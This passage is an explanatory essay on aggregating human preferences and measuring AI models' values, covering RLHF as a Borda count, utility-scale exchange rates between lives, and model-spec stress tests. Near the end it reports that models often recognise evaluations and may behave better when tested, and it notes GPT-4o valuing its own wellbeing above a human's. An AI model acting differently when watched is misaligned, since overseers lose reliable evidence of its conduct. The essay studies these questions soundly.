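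Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. He showed that no method that turns every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet three desirable conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. The group's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. No single person should get their way regardless of what the others want.

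The theorem covers methods that use only rankings. Suzumura (1996), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Extended Sympathy Type*, quotes the view behind this restriction, that interpersonal comparison of utilities "has no meaning". Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility disappears if we allow comparisons. Adding up welfare, for example, meets all of Arrow's conditions once everyone's welfare is in the same unit. So the theorem is partly an argument against Robbins's objections to comparing people's welfare, because a government that refuses to make such comparisons will have trouble choosing consistently.

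Voters can also gain by misreporting what they want. Someone whose favourite option has no chance may vote instead for a less preferred option that could win. Baum cites proofs by Gibbard and Satterthwaite that, under common conditions, no voting rule can remove the incentive to misreport. The people who best understand an AI adviser's voting rule would therefore have the most influence over its advice.

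Parties can bargain without comparing one side's welfare with the other's. In the solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, each side's gain is how much better off it would be than if the talks failed, and the parties choose the agreement with the highest product of gains. The table compares this rule with two others for three invented closure packages.

| Package | Workers' gain | Region's gain | Sum | Smaller gain | Product |
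|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 400 |
| B | 16 | 27 | 43 | 16 | 432 |
| C | 10 | 36 | 46 | 10 | 360 |

Maximizing the sum gives C, maximizing the smaller gain gives A, and Nash's rule gives B. Doubling the scale of the workers' welfare changes the sums for A, B and C to 60, 59 and 56, so the first rule now gives A. The smaller gains become 20, 27 and 20, so the second rule now gives B. The products all double, so Nash's rule still gives B, and it can be applied without knowing which scale is right.

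The drawback of bargaining is that the outcome depends on what each side could get without a deal. A company that can stop a closure in court for years will get better terms than one that can't, even if its shareholders need the money less. Those who can't take part get nothing. The original proposal to close the plant now would reduce the workers' welfare by 100, so they would refuse it unless somebody compensated them. The downwind region would gain only 40, so it couldn't fully compensate them even if welfare could be transferred like money. Future people would gain enough to make up the difference, but they can't compensate anyone today. A government could roughly include them in the bargain by paying the workers now with a loan that future taxpayers repay, but no such arrangement exists for the fish.

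### What happens when people rate an AI system's answers

Developers combine people's views whenever they train a language model on ratings, usually without deliberately choosing a rule for doing so. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose one deliberately and draw on voting theory.

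Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell had found in 2023 that the standard method of training on comparisons amounts to a familiar voting rule, the Borda count, which scores each option by how often it beats the others. Suppose that 100 raters see three replies about the coal plant. Reply A advises waiting two years, reply B advises closing now, and reply C says the same as B but more clumsily. Sixty raters prefer A to B and B to C. The other forty prefer B to C and C to A. If raters compare each pair equally often, the wins per hundred comparisons are:

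- A: 60 against B and 60 against C, or 120
- B: 40 against A and 100 against C, or 140
- C: 40 against A and none against B, or 40

The model learns to advise closing now, though 60% of the raters would rather it advised waiting. Without reply C, it would have learned to advise waiting. B may be a decent compromise, since it is nobody's last choice, so the result isn't simply a mistake. But the model's advice shouldn't depend on whether somebody included a clumsy copy of one reply. Conitzer and colleagues discuss voting rules that resist such copies.

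Comparisons also don't show how much people care. If 51 raters slightly prefer an early closure and 49 would lose their livelihoods, a simple count of preferences favours the 51. In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang calculated how far average satisfaction can fall below the best achievable level when a developer learns only from comparisons. They proved that the standard methods can do very badly in the worst case, and that a method that looks for the policy hardest to beat in head-to-head comparisons has the best possible worst-case guarantee. The worst case may not be typical, so these results don't show that deployed models are failing, but they are a reason to check.

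In another 2025 paper, Liu, Long and colleagues prove that cycles like the one among the three closing dates become almost certain as the number of raters and replies grows, if people's rankings are sufficiently random. Training with reward can't represent such a cycle, because it gives each reply a single score, and no set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. Real rankings are less random than the proof assumes, since most people dislike rude or false replies, so cycles should be rarer in practice. They are most likely on contested matters, such as when to close a coal plant.

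A developer could ask people for their views in a setting that makes them more impartial, instead of combining their existing preferences. Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in five studies with 2,508 participants, published in 2023. In one version, each participant belonged to a group of four that harvested trees, some on dense fields and others on sparse ones. An AI assistant could either help those with the poorest fields or work mostly where it would add most to the group's total. Some participants chose between these options before they knew which field they would have, a condition Rawls called a veil of ignorance. These participants chose to help the worst off more often than those who knew their position, and were more likely to stand by their choice when they later learned how it affected them.

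Harsanyi had argued that a rational person behind the veil would maximize average welfare, and Rawls that such a person would protect the worst off. The participants leaned towards Rawls. Their attitudes to risk didn't explain this, and they often mentioned fairness without prompting. Encouragingly, a simple change to a question can make people less partial to themselves. However, the stakes were small, and everyone behind the veil knew they would turn out to be a person with a field, so nobody had to consider being a carp or someone born in fifty years.

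In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) doubt that asking people can ever replace moral judgement. (This is Kevin Baum; the framework of standing, measurement and aggregation is Seth Baum's.) Their example is a system that must decide whether to remove a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. The picture shows a naked child in agony, and she is still alive today, but it is also an important historical record. Someone has to weigh these considerations. If the developers put the matter to a vote, each voter weighs them privately, and the developers see only the total.

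The same would be true of a vote on the coal plant. Some voters would be thinking of the fitter, some of their electricity bills and a few of the river, and a count of the votes wouldn't show how much weight each had received. If developers trained a model on the result, they could only infer the weight it gave each interest from its choices.

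## Can the values inside a system be measured?

An evaluator could infer such a weight by varying the stakes until the recommendation changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the adviser on the coal plant recommends waiting if the smoke would make fewer than 40 local children ill, and closing the plant at once otherwise. When the evaluator places the same children across the border, the recommendation changes only at 80. The adviser seems to count a foreign child's asthma half as much as a local child's.

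That figure would be of little use unless it passed four tests. The same questions should give about the same answer next week. Rewording the questions should not change the answer much either, because if listing the illnesses before the costs moves the second figure from 80 to 50, the ratio depends on the order of the information. The figure should predict what the model does elsewhere, such as when it drafts a permit for a steelworks. And the evaluator should be able to distinguish it from the designers' stated intentions, because a model trained to say that all children matter equally will probably say so when asked, whatever it recommends about the plant.

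### A scale built from forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure what language models value in general. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed each of 23 models two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each pair ten times in each order.

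They then fitted a scale to the answers. They assumed that the utility of each outcome varies from one answer to the next, around an average μ with a spread σ. The chance that the model picks x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ uses the bell curve to convert the number in brackets into a probability. If closing the plant has an average utility of 0.9, waiting has 0.3, and each has a spread of 0.5, the number is 0.6 ÷ 0.71 = 0.85, and the formula predicts that the model will pick closing about 80% of the time. A computer adjusts the averages and spreads until the predicted percentages match the observed ones as closely as possible.

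The researchers checked the scale by using it to predict choices they had held back. In the later version that Mazeika and colleagues presented at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, the scale for OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted 92.0% of these choices correctly, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples showed circular preferences like the voters' over the three closing dates. So the answers are not random, and the method does well on the first test.

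The researchers could also predict a large model's preferences from its internal state almost as well as from the fitted scale. But unlike Sofroniew and colleagues, who steered a model with emotion vectors, they did not use the patterns they found to steer the model, so it is unclear whether those patterns cause its choices.

### Exchange rates between lives

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues used options that differed in number and nationality, and fitted a curve for each country:

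U(N) = a × ln N + b

N is the number of lives and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant a sets how fast utility rises with the number of lives, and b is the utility of one life. If a is 0.5 for both countries, and b is 1.15 for Japan and 0 for the United States, then one Japanese life has about the same utility as ten American lives, because 0.5 × ln 10 ≈ 1.15.

Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten Christian lives for one atheist's and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If asked outright, the model may deny having preferences like these, such as favoring one country's people over another's. The trade-off rates therefore can't simply reflect what OpenAI taught it to say, which is the method's main advantage over a questionnaire.

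However, a model whose preferences depend only weakly on the number of lives will produce extreme exchange rates. If the gap between the two curves stays at 1.15 but *a* falls to 0.25, the model's preferences imply that one Japanese life is worth about a hundred American ones. If *a* rises to 1, the rate is about three to one. A shocking rate may therefore come from a modest preference combined with the insensitivity to numbers that Bloom criticizes in human empathy.

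The question is also ambiguous, because the model has to choose which state of the world it would prefer without being told what happens to the people in the other option. Someone might prefer to hear of lives saved in a poor country because they assume more people there were in danger, without thinking an American's life is worth less. In an informal rerun of the comparison by religion, GPT-4o's answers to the original wording implied an exchange rate of 5.9 Christians to one atheist. When the wording specified that the people not saved would die, the rate fell to 1.4.

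### Adding a neutral option

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested how much models' answers change when questions are presented differently in ways that shouldn't matter. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for an answer's text instead of its number, often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

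The researchers also had models judge pairs of cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to suggest opposite cultural values. Asking the models for reasons before the rating had a large effect on their preference between a long-term and a short-term outlook (0.77 on the researchers' measure), but an effect of only 0.015 on their attitudes to hierarchy. Some preferences are evidently much more stable than others, so an evaluator has to check each one.

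Khan and colleagues' most damaging result concerns the exchange rates. They asked GPT-4o to compare the lives of people from 11 countries on a four-point scale that forced it to favour one side, and it ranked the countries unequally, much as Mazeika's group had found. When they added a middle option, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair. They conclude that the answers depend largely on how researchers ask and don't reveal a stable preference.

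This doesn't quite show that the preference was an illusion. A manager may say he has no preference between a man and a woman for a job, and still pick the man when he has to choose. Developers would also train a model to say "no preference" about human lives, so that answer may reflect only their intentions. And a habit of breaking ties in Japan's favour could not by itself produce a rate of ten to one, because someone who valued Japanese and American lives equally would save nine Americans over one Japanese person. A useful next step would be to offer the neutral option when the numbers are unequal. If GPT-4o still expressed no preference between one life and nine, it would be declining to compare them, which is different from valuing lives equally.

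Mazeika and colleagues can answer part of the criticism. When two options are close in value, some models always pick A, or always pick B, regardless of the order in which the options appear. Mazeika's group interprets this as indifference under a forced choice. Averaging over both orders turns these answers into an even split, and the resulting scale predicts other choices better, which supports their interpretation. They also translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and embedded the questions in a programming task. GPT-4o's scales from all these versions correlated strongly with one another.

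Those correlations are less reassuring than they look. Two scales that include both kayaks and asteroid strikes will correlate as long as the model consistently ranks asteroid strikes low. They could correlate almost perfectly and still rank Japan and the United States in opposite orders.

A discussion of the forum post *frontier llm race sex exchange rates* quotes Mazeika as conceding that letting models reason before they answer brings the exchange rates much closer to 1. If so, the published rates describe snap judgements. An adviser would normally reason before recommending a closing date, so its considered answers matter more. But reasoning doesn't remove every bias, since it strengthened the preference for identified victims in Raiyan's experiment.

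### Newer models, and results that expire

The rates for GPT-4o are now out of date. The post *frontier llm race sex exchange rates* shares an outsider's rerun on later models, using a similar method. Only one model was roughly egalitarian across both race and sex. The rerun has the same weaknesses as the original, but it suggests that GPT-4o was not the only model with unequal rates.

The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* compares 2026 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its method is close to that of Mazeika, who works at the centre. A model gives a brief reason and then picks one of two people, companies or countries. The centre ranks these options by Elo score, as Sofroniew and colleagues ranked activities. It uses several wordings of each question and publishes the models' reasons, so outsiders can see how far a ranking depends on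 the wording.

The dashboard's questions, though, are about trust and influence, not lives. For example, one is which of two countries the model trusts more to be a force for good. A person can distrust a government and care a great deal about those who live under it, so the ranking doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 would give the farmer abroad less weight. The centre also discards refusals, so a model that declined 90% of the comparisons would still get a ranking based on the other 10%.

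Even a sound measurement may soon be out of date. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) tested how much money models would invest in business pitches. In the tests that used American universities, GPT-5.6 Sol at first invested €32,326 more when the pitch involved an elite university. Five weeks later, it invested €880 less when the pitch involved one. The model's name and the researchers' settings were the same, and it agreed to invest in about 97% of cases both times. The audit could not rule out that OpenAI had changed the underlying system. The analysis was exploratory and the amounts varied widely, so chance may explain part of the drop. Still, it would be unwise for a government to rely on a two-month-old audit of its AI adviser.

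### Values in real conversations

Researchers can avoid artificial questions by studying a model's real conversations. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which the reply depended more on judgement than on fact. To protect users' privacy, no person read the conversations. Instead, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had also taken part in most of them, labelled the values in each reply.

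Here, a value meant any consideration about what is good or right that seemed to guide Claude's reply. If a user complained that his job didn't suit him and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". The labels covered 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Claude strongly resisted the user's values in only 3.0% of conversations, mostly when a request was likely to break Anthropic's rules.

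This method does well on the third test because it observes the behaviour that the other methods try to predict. It is much less informative about how strongly Claude holds a value. Human reviewers accepted 98.8% of a sample of the labels, but that shows only that the labels fit the replies. A reply can discuss "elderly welfare" at length and still recommend the cheapest care home. A label also doesn't show how much an adviser would give up for a value. Two advisers could both earn the label "harm prevention" even if one would close the plant to protect a single child and the other only to protect a thousand.

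Huang and colleagues found that many of the values fit Anthropic's training aims of being helpful, honest and harmless, and they take this as a sign that Claude generally behaves as intended. This is weak evidence, because the labelling model had the same kind of training and might describe almost any reply in those terms. A labelling model from another company would be a better check. The method can detect some departures from what Anthropic wants, since a few undesirable values came from conversations in which users might have got round Claude's safeguards. But the researchers dropped any label that only one or a few conversations had produced, which protects users but could also hide a rare act of cruelty.

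### When written principles conflict

Ordinary conversations seldom force a model to give up one value for another. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) drew 150,000 random pairs of values from Huang's list and had AI models write requests that brought each pair into conflict. In one request, a user who will address the board in half an hour wants a paragraph with no caveats, promising that moving to the cloud will definitely halve the company's IT costs.

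Twelve models answered more than 300,000 requests. Claude 4 Opus scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the twelve scores and counted 1.5 or more as high. For example, if six models scored 2 and six scored 5, the standard deviation would be exactly 1.5. The models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

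Zhang's group then tested whether five OpenAI models followed OpenAI's Model Spec, with three AI judges deciding by majority whether each answer complied. This comes as close as any of these studies to separating conduct from stated intention. All five models' answers broke the Spec on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, but on 5.1% of those where the five had disagreed strongly. When five different answers all break the rules, the rules themselves may be at fault. If one principle requires the adviser to follow the plant manager's instructions and another requires it to protect people downwind, there may be no answer that satisfies both. Zhang's group found contradictions of this general kind in the Spec.

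The judges, however, agreed with each other only about 70% of the time, and scored 0.42 on a measure where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement came from reading the same principles differently. The three judges had the full text and still disagreed about what it requires, so nobody can say exactly how far a model has departed from it.

The study also found that Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI and Grok models efficiency. There was no pattern by company on "social equity and justice", so a government could not have used an adviser's maker to predict how the adviser would treat conflicting groups. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may differ.

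### Animals and people not yet born

Most tests of how models regard animals have asked for opinions. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) gave 17 models statements that discriminate against animals because of their species. It asked whether each statement was speciesist and, separately, whether it was morally wrong. On average the models recognized 86% of the statements as speciesist but judged far fewer to be morally wrong. An earlier version of Meta's Llama condemned the most, 53.1%, and recognized 96.3%. OpenAI's o3-mini recognized 47.2% and condemned 22.8%.

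The models judged it wrong in 49% of cases to use animals for fur, and in 28% of cases to use them for meat. The animals' suffering can hardly explain the difference, since a farmed pig may suffer as much as a farmed mink. The models probably learned it from people, who are more likely to eat meat than to wear fur.

AnimalHarmBench, another benchmark from 2025, comes a little closer to measuring conduct. Models answer questions about animals, and other language models judge whether the replies make harm to animals more or less likely. But a model could do well by adding a kind sentence about fish to every answer and still leave the river out of its recommendation on the coal plant. To find out how much weight the model gives the carp, an evaluator would have to vary the number of fish killed and see whether the recommended closing date changes. Mazeika and colleagues' method could also supply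 a rate, since it can be applied to animal species as well as countries and can even use a goat as the unit.

They also asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum after one to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers followed a hyperbolic curve, as people's tend to, with the value of a delayed reward falling steeply at first and then more slowly. But this measures patience about money over five years, and it doesn't show how much the model cares about someone born in 2110. A better test would change only the date of a set of deaths, keeping their number, cause and certainty the same.

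### Words, actions and the suspicion of a test

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether their scale also predicts answers to open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a museum in Boston. The largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time. This is fair evidence that the scale describes more than a habit of answering forced choices, but the scenario was hypothetical and the model had nothing to lose by its answer.

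The same values would be at stake if an AI agent scheduled maintenance at the plant, though nobody would ask it how much children's health matters. It would have a budget, a deadline and a folder of files, one of which showed that running the old filters for another month would pollute the air downwind. Whether the agent used that file would be better evidence of concern for children than any opinion it expressed about them.

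Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. The final version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized the blackmail scenario as one. Needham and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could tell tests from real use much better than chance. Forced choices are especially easy to recognize as tests. One of Mazeika's questions, which few users would need answered for their work, is whether the model would rather save a child from a terminal illness or save OpenAI's model weights (the numbers that make up its trained models) from deletion.

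If models tailor their answers to please the examiner, good results deserve more suspicion than bad ones. GPT-4o is unlikely to have traded ten Americans for one Japanese person in order to look good, though the wording of the questions may have produced that exchange rate. An evaluator can estimate how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior by giving it the same decision twice, once as an obvious quiz and once within a realistic job with real-looking files. A large difference between the two results would mean that quiz scores are a poor guide to conduct. Realistic tests are hardest to build for the highest-stakes decisions, because people seldom give a language model control of something like a power grid, and a test that appears to do so looks suspicious for that reason alone.

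### Values that may not fit on a scale

All this assumes that a model's values fit on a utility scale, which requires that, for any two outcomes, the model either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that some options are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good. Suppose an adviser can't say whether the valley's mining traditions matter more than its river. If the two mattered equally, a small improvement to one, such as a hundred more fish in the river, should make the adviser favor it. If the adviser still can't say which matters more, the two weren't equal, and they may have no common measure.

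A forced choice between "A" and "B" hides the difference between a tie and options that can't be compared, because the model may split its answers evenly in both cases. Repeating the question with small improvements to one option could reveal the difference. If the options were truly tied, the answers would shift to the improved one at once, whereas if they couldn't be compared, the answers might stay near an even split over a wide range of improvements. In the fitted scale, this would appear as a large spread, σ, which an erratic model would also produce. Mazeika and colleagues treat the greater decisiveness of larger models as a sign of coherence, but in an adviser, decisiveness about the river and the mine could be a fault.

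The government must still pick a date, but its choice doesn't prove that there is an exchange rate, even if someone could read it that way. The choice shows only which option the government picked. It doesn't show that anyone compared the two on a single scale, or that the choice was right.

The same is true of a model. If every version of a question showed that GPT-4o valued one Japanese life at ten American ones, that would be a well-established fact about GPT-4o, but it wouldn't justify treating Americans that way. Agreement between models wouldn't help much either. Mazeika's group found that the scales of more capable models are more alike, and suggests that this is because the models learned from much the same text. If so, their agreement is not independent evidence.

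Mazeika and colleagues propose replacing a model's values with those of a citizens' assembly. They tested the idea by simulating an assembly, with a large Llama model playing six Americans for each question, using profiles drawn largely from census data. After they trained a smaller Llama model on the votes, it agreed with the assembly's majority 90.6% of the time, up from 73.2%. This shows that developers can change what a model chooses, but a language model cast every vote. When Khan and colleagues told models to answer as people from particular countries, even with the best prompts the models' answers differed from real people's almost twice as much as people in different countries differ from one another. An assembly of real citizens would have a much better claim to set a model's values, though it would not include people abroad or animals.
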